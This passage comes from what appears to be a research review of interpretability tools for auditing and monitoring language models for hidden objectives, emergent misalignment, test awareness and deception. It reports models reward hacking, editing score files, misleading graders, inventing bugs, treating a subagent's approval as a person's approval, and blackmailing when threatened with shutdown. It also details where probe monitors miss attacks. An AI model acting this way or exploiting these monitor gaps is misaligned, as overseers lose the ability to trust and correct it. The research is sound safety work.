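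A likely explanation is that the training strengthens an existing representation of a bad character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes such characters as personas that a model learns from its training text. The accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a sparse autoencoder entry that was active in every emergently misaligned model it examined. This entry was the most effective of those tested at steering the original model towards misalignment. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play someone else. The search began with the entries whose activity changed most during fine-tuning, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging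 misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Such a search can miss an entry if its link to behaviour changed but its activity barely did.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf computed a four-dimensional subspace from these differences in each of four domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

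Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and tested the subspace in several ways. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated both coherent and misaligned.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from activations throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at the highest strength that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

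Removing the subspace during training stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice even in the training domain, where the share of answers that followed the training examples fell from 90% to zero. The model then had nothing bad to generalise, so although removal looks like a perfect defence, this result does not show that the subspace carries narrow training into other topics. The steering result is more informative because the model had no harmful training, and a random vector of the same length had no effect.

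When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions or reflect the limits of the intervention. How one intervenes on the subspace during training also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering the model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering.

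Separately fine-tuned models change in similar ways. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matching form. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five attention heads ranked highest for misalignment were the same in all three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B. Copying these heads' activations from one version to another partly preserved their function.

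The evidence for a shared persona is good, but Nadaf's study covers only one model, which had already been through post-training, so it cannot show that the subspace comes from pretraining. The study also did not find the contrast that defines emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code produces more misaligned answers than training on the same code presented for teaching. The rate was 1.8–5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching version.

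Reinforcement learning can also make some concepts more active in a model. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model from MacDiarmid and colleagues that had learned to hack its reward in programming tasks and had then become misaligned more broadly. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high in the lens's output at the start of the model's answers to ordinary programming requests. These words were already prominent after the model was trained on synthetic documents describing reward hacks, before any reinforcement learning, so text that only describes a bad behaviour can activate related concepts before the model is rewarded for it. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks made these concepts more active, and later safety training only partly reduced their activity.

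Removing such a disposition afterwards is difficult. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model so that they could no longer write into the persona subspace. Adding the persona vector brought the misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit. When the persona subspace was fitted again, about 97% of it lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear. A prompt inviting the bad behaviour also made the edited model favour misaligned answers again.

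## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An audit checks one model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about. The model's answers may not reveal such behaviour, because training can make a behaviour rare without removing what produces it. Auditors have often relied on the model's written reasoning too, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

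### The order of an audit

An auditor with access to a model's weights can combine the methods described so far in six steps:

1. Write down which behaviours to look for and which situations would bring them out. Odd answers in routine tests are a good source of ideas, and so is anything that training may have rewarded by mistake.
2. Run the model and an earlier checkpoint on the same texts, and record where their activations differ.
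3. Rank the directions that changed. Check their activity and their effect on the output separately.
4. Put the highest-ranked directions into words, and check each description on new texts and with a second method.
5. Ablate, steer or patch each direction, and compare the effect with that of random and high-variance directions.
6. Find the behaviour itself on new prompts, or find the training data that taught it.

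Step 2 narrows the search to changes made after the chosen checkpoint. Anthropic compares it to the diff tools programmers use to review only the 50 changed lines in a million-line program. It misses any flaw that was already present at the checkpoint.

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this before the model's release. Descriptions from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) showed the model treating one user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different answer language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming answer and hardly ever named another foreign language.

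This suggested that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the data. Their hypothesis had predicted an unusual kind of record, so finding it is strong support, even though they had not compared checkpoints or intervened on a direction. Retraining without those records would show whether they caused the whole problem.

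### The auditing game

Nobody knows how many hidden behaviours a production model has, so an audit that finds none could be correct or could have missed them all. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

The best-known example comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. It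 also acted on the other five, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective as well as the specific behaviours it was trained on.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

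The game shows that expert teams with enough access can find a hidden objective of this kind. It doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because only four teams played and weights and data were given out together. Later experiments with automated auditors suggest that it was mostly the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found an agent could solve the game with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but not with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. The agent may have used the SAE mainly to search for text that revealed the objective.

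Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on general text only and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases. Agents with the NLA could do this without any training data, but the SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found an NLA description of it as a known reward model bias.

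Two details make this result less general than it looks. The activations came from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. Descriptions from an NLA trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA is also a copy of the audited model, so its information about the Oxford study may have come from its own weights instead of the activation. Information from the weights can help other auditors too, but it makes a description weaker evidence about what the model represented at that token.

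Access to more data did not always help the agents. Those that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all the training data, because the second group expected the problem to come from post-training and looked mainly there.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on the same model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the J-lens was applied to a version without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the misaligned model. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for. Without the second model for comparison, an auditor could easily overlook them in a list that also included "ai", "chat", "assistant" and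 "prompt". Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model organism, so other groups can run this kind of test.

### AuditBench

A method may work on one model organism only because of how that organism was made. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B. They combined 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, with two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to hide it.

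The first training method used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected those answers and used another model to rewrite them to reveal nothing. They then trained each model either on the rewritten answers alone or on both sets, with the rewritten answers as good examples and the originals as bad ones. Models trained on both sets disclosed the behaviour less.

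The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per model.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
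| A helper model writes many prompts, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many prompts along with the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions did best among the internal tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models trained on documents and then only on rewritten answers, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models trained on conversations, the two scores differed by about one point.

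The type of training mattered more than which tool the agent used. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall score across all four groups, each with 14 models, was 58.0%, so it averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Ordinary post-training also relies heavily on example conversations, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a real audit.

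A tool can score low even when its output contains the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested separately but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, could not tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. The benchmark therefore measures how much a tool helps Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger agent might benefit more from the same output.

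Tools can also differ in which behaviours they help uncover. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. It identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without.

The benchmark leaves out two things that matter for the steps above. None of the 13 configurations compared the target with the model it was trained from. Every target also had a hidden behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise nine wrong predictions if the tenth was right, so the scores do not show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

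### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing checkpoints can work very well on model organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods partly because Minder and colleagues had found in 2025 that simple techniques could reveal what some document-trained models had been fine-tuned on. The main technique runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averages the difference over the first few tokens:

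δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base).

δ points towards the model's fine-tuning topic even on unrelated text. Applying the logit lens to δ gives words from the training data, and steering with δ makes the model write text similar to that data.

A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the ideal change to an activation is c on text about the training topic and zero on all other text, and a share p of the training data is about the topic. If the model can only learn one constant shift, the shift with the smallest average squared error is pc, and the remaining error is p(1 − p)‖c‖². When all the training data is about the topic (p = 1), the constant shift has no error, so training does not teach the model to restrict it to the topic. If only half the data is about the topic (p = 0.5), an error of 0.25‖c‖² remains, and the model can reduce it by learning when to apply the shift.

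This is also the main objection to relying on model organisms. Real post-training covers many subjects, so a model is less likely to learn a constant shift towards one of them, and an auditor who reads δ may find a less clear signal. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training, such as chat training. In AuditBench, the conversation-trained models were harder to audit than the others, which fits this explanation because half of their training data was ordinary. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the mixed data may not fully explain the difference.

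### Reference models and neurons

An outside auditor may not have an earlier checkpoint. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the model with a panel of other models instead:

1. Run four reference models on the same text and train one dictionary for all of them. A shared encoder reads the four activations and produces a single list of strengths z, with 65,536 entries, and each model has its own decoder.
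2. Describe the entries once. The dictionary and its descriptions form the atlas.
3. Run the new model and the reference models on the same text, and fit a matrix D that predicts the new model's activation h from z.
4. Train a second dictionary on the residual, h − Dz.

The strengths in z come only from the reference models, so anything the new model represents but the reference models do not should end up in the residual. For the same reason, a flaw that all the reference models share would look normal.

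Wu and Che tested this by planting three objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's model of the planets, and arguing for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The top entry of the residual dictionary matched the planted objective in all six runs they ranked, which covered three random seeds for each model. Intervening on the residual reduced the planted behaviour to zero for every objective in both models. On Mistral, neither an SAE trained on that model alone nor a dictionary shared by two models ranked the objective first. These objectives are narrow and conspicuous, so they may be easy to find for the same reason as δ.

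Much of the residual is probably ordinary content that the dictionary reconstructs badly, not something peculiar to the model. The atlas left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, and a second atlas that included Qwen among its reference models still left 53% unexplained.

In the original Qwen model, which had no planted objective, the residual contained a group of entries about emergency powers, suspending the media and putting public order above individual rights. Steering along these entries changed how the model framed political questions but did not change its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che present this as a difference between Qwen and the four reference models on the prompts they used, not as evidence of a hidden objective.

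If the base model is available, an auditor can also compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning. This needs no dictionary, because fine-tuning leaves each neuron in its place. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron this way in model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning (where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output). They report that the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. A description of a neuron in the base model may therefore still be useful after fine-tuning.

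They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a low score on a knowledge test would not have revealed. Some hid it through mechanisms that resemble backdoors.

### Unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the behavioural part of an audit less reliable. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

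No one can observe the model's belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether their measurement changed in situations where the belief should change. They took 50 random tokens from each response and generated an NLA description for each. They counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of the 50. The grading model agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions. They then made three comparisons:

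- Tests against real use. They flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions from real use, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.
- Steering. They added or subtracted a direction derived from prompts that announce a test. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations.
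- More realistic prompts. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. The share fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some differences were within the noise.

The first comparison is the most persuasive. Steering adds a direction for "this is a test" to the activations, so a description that then mentions a test shows that the NLA can read the direction, but not that the model believes it is being tested. The rewritten prompts also changed the format, for example from a multiple-choice question to a casual message, and Devbunova's results show how easily format can be mistaken for awareness. The researchers reduced this problem by telling the grading model to ignore descriptions of format alone.

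The percentages mean little. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 39% of transcripts. The baseline of 2 in 50 is also consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model's written reasoning contained, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even right next to the sentences where the model wrote that it suspected one.

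### Removing the thought of a test

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of a similar blackmail scenario. In the J-lens readout, "leverage" and "scandal" ranked high while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" ranked high when it read about its own shutdown. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readout early in the prompt.

To test whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, they ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They ran each version 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3% with the ablation, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

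If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half would be about 1 in 10,000. The effect is therefore probably real for these prompts, but there were only six, and the researchers chose the words from readouts on the same prompts. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

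The removed vectors may have represented more than the suspicion. Some of the words, such as "fake", "sham" and the fragment "fals", also relate to dishonesty, and removing them might have made the model less alert to wrongdoing. Ablating words for dishonesty but not those for tests would help check this explanation, and ablating the same number of unrelated words would measure the general damage from ablation. In the ablated runs, the model's reasoning treated the shutdown as real, which favours the original interpretation.

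### How auditors corroborated other findings

Most of the other findings about production models are based on single transcripts. The first row includes an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE entry contributed to an output.

| Behaviour | Reading from activations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 gave the correct sum, 491, and did not mention that a rigged tool had returned 492. | NLA: the model had computed 491 in advance. Deception appeared only at the token with the misreported answer. | An attribution graph also showed that the model had computed the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. |
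| Opus 4.6 could not find a bug and invented one. | J-lens: "panic" as it changed its plan, then "fake" | The transcript shows the invention. |
| Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system. | J-lens: "manipulation" and "realistic" | The transcript shows the edit. |
| Opus 4.6 had a subagent approve its action and treated this as a person's approval. | J-lens: "fake", "fraud" and "unsafe" | The transcript shows the approval. |
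| Opus 4.5 ignored search results that an auditor had made up. | J-lens: "fake", "injection" and "fraud" | The results really were fabricated. |
| Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and wrote in its code that it had not. | NLA: the statement was meant to mislead a grader. | The code contradicts the statement. |

In the middle four rows and the last one, the other evidence confirms what happened but not the model's reasons, which come only from the reading. The first row has better support because the same computation was also examined with a second method.

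That row also shows how context can mislead an auditor. In a J-lens analysis of a similar case, "hiding" ranked high before the tool returned its wrong answer. The system prompt had told the model that users could not see the tool's output, which is enough to explain the word, but an auditor could mistake it for a sign that the model planned to deceive.

### What a clean audit shows

An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring when its methods detect a larger share of existing flaws. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best AuditBench tool did overall, a clean result lowers that chance to 9.5%. At the 31% detection rate for conversation-trained models, a clean result lowers it only to 15%. Both figures assume that real hidden behaviours are no harder to find than planted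 ones.

Repeating a test many times does not solve this problem. Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 runs before the ablation. The usual statistical bound puts the true rate below about 1.7%, but only for situations that the model is equally likely to recognise as tests.

A clean result also covers only the material that the auditor searched. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model, the J-lens showed signs of deception only on coding prompts, so an audit without coding tasks would have missed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar gap. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million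 transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. This result is much more reassuring because it covers far more transcripts, although the scan could still have failed to detect an incident.

Developers combine audits with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The alignment assessment alone supports only "unlikely". The stronger conclusion also rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models.

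Several lines of evidence are more reliable than one only if they don't fail together. If two assessments each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that both miss it is 4% when their errors are independent, but up to 20% when their errors share a cause. Test awareness could be a shared cause because it could have distorted the assessments of earlier models as well as the current one. In the report's limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness may be greater than it believes. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, but doesn't claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

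METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

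Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed with the overall conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore does not extend to a more capable model, even if an audit of that model finds nothing.

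## Using a subspace to monitor for unwanted behaviour

A monitor runs on every conversation after release and raises an alarm when the model's activations suggest unwanted behaviour, whereas an audit happens once, on texts the auditor has chosen. Probes are practical for monitoring because the model computes its activations anyway, so scoring a token takes only one more dot product.

The main alternative to monitoring a subspace is to read the model's answers and written reasoning, which may reveal less as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore prioritised monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, alongside one-off investigations of misbehaviour.

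### From token scores to one score

The monitor gives each token the score s = w·h + b, where h is the activation and w is the direction. Because a monitor only reads activations, w should be a filter, such as the weights of a regularised logistic regression. For a subspace of several dimensions, the classifier's inputs are the activation's coordinates in the subspace. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), restricting probes for deception and flattery to the main directions along which activations differ between personas helped them generalise to new datasets. A classifier with fewer inputs probably has fewer chances to learn quirks of its training set.

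Averaging token scores can miss a harmful request that is a tiny part of a long text, while taking the maximum score makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The mean score is 2 in a 400-token prompt but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. The maximum is 5 at any length, but a single high-scoring harmless token can also set off an alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores 5, a harmless prompt has a 0.04% chance of a false alarm at 400 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000.

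Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. One probe that used maxima caught all of them but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

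The selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 5 and nine tokens scoring −1 average only −0.4. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts, although it was trained without any long prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

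The best rule depends on the concept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looked for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Rules that averaged over all tokens did best, and a probe on the last token alone did poorly, probably because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation.

### Setting the threshold

A researcher sets the threshold by scoring a large sample of harmless conversations from ordinary traffic. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is the score that 1% of those conversations exceed.

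Lower rates need larger samples. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m harmless conversations. The true false alarm rate can be above α only if all m of them scored below the level that a share α of harmless traffic exceeds, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability at 5% or less requires

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This gives 59 conversations for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this condition to decide whether to set a threshold for a dataset. One of Gao's four datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases available for setting one, too few even for a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe had an AUC of 0.874.

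The researcher also has to decide what counts as one case. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, when the checks are independent. If the checks always agree, the chance stays at 5%. The actual rate is usually between the two, so it is safer to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

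### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad, and the monitor detects 95% of them:

| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.01% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

Blocking users at the 1% rate would punish about 105 harmless conversations for every bad one. It is better to pass the monitor's alarms to a second check that uses more compute. Suppose a language model processes the 10,094 flagged transcripts and confirms 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A person would then review about 86 bad and 100 harmless transcripts, and the language model would have processed only 1% of the traffic. This calculation is optimistic, because a transcript that misleads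 the probe may well mislead the language model too.

The table also uses a 95% detection rate in both columns, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms normally lowers detection, and the AUC does not show by how much. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every bad case, and every bad case scores above the other 92%. The AUC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases catches none of the bad ones.

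Gao found almost exactly this with an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B. The agent read a tool's output that contained planted instructions, and a probe on its next step predicted whether it would carry them out. The probe had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, so thresholds chosen on the calibration data did not give the intended rates on the test data. Gao calls the test insufficient because it had fewer than the 40 bad cases required in advance. Still, catching none of 38 makes a detection rate above 8% unlikely for cases of this kind.

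### Comparison with monitors that read text

A text monitor could in principle match any probe. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text it has read, so the activations give a reader with unlimited skill no information beyond that text. A probe can be better in practice because real text monitors are imperfect, or because the probe takes less compute. Any claim that a probe is useful therefore needs a comparison with a text monitor given the same conversation up to the same point.

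Kramár and colleagues made this comparison with Gemini models that read and classified each request. They trained their probes on short requests and on conversations of several turns, including harmless questions about security. The test data came from different sources than the training data. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The table gives error rates on the test data.

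| | Selected probe | Linear probe, mean score | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
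| Missed: known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The selected probe does about as well as Flash on short attacks and better on long prompts and known jailbreaks. However, it misses about twice as many attacks that are spread over several turns or hidden in a story. Its weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

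Kramár and colleagues combined the two kinds of monitor by using the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and sending the cases in between to Flash. With 8% of cases going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide. Unlike using Flash to check every alarm from the probe, this method can also catch an attack that the probe scored just below its usual threshold. The results informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

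In the high-stakes study, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B using conversations written by GPT-4o. They removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label from a few words. The six test sets were much more varied and included medical dialogues, mental health posts and tool use. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used about a millionth of the compute.

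At a 1% false alarm rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm affects a user. The probe was more useful as a first filter. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that read only the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain did as well as when it read all of them.

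GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. This is less worrying because McKenzie and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found good agreement, but people and GPT-4o could still make the same errors.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that measures of a model's confidence in its output detected invented facts better than activation probes did in every model tested above 410 million parameters. However, the probes could flag a question before the model had written anything. Steering along the probe's direction corrected no answers in any of the seven models, another case in which a direction that detects a problem does not control it.

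The shortcut direction that Wu and Tang used during reinforcement learning is a candidate detector for reward hacking. Its AUC of 0.97 was measured on only one kind of programming problem. As Gao's agent shows, an AUC this high is also not enough to determine how many hacks a monitor would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

### What deception probes learn

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They gave a model simple factual statements as its own answers, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations on the answer which instruction the model had received. The statements were identical in both conditions, and the training data left out each answer's last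 five tokens, so the probe could not just learn which statements were false.

This probe transferred surprisingly well to scenarios in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test, with an AUC above 0.96. On one dataset, a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers missed only 4% of deceptive ones.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. The average AUC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

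They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, and none of the other choices explained more than 3%. The figure for the instruction was almost the same with Llama 3.3 70B. This fits Noël's finding that the direction for recognising a test depends heavily on the wording used to announce the test in the prompts.

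Replacing the general instruction with one that describes a specific kind of deception improved detection. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the AUC on the worst dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best instruction for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe across all ten. The 0.797 figure is too favourable because Natarajan and colleagues chose each instruction by its score on the test data. However, their experiments with synthetic data suggest that matching the instruction to the type of deception also works when the type is known in advance. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

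Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. One explanation is that each kind of deception has its own direction, and another is that each dataset contains its own shortcut, such as a phrase that appears only in the prompts that lead to lies. Either could produce high scores within a dataset. Natarajan and colleagues' main baselines were also other probes, so we don't know how well a text monitor would do on the same data.

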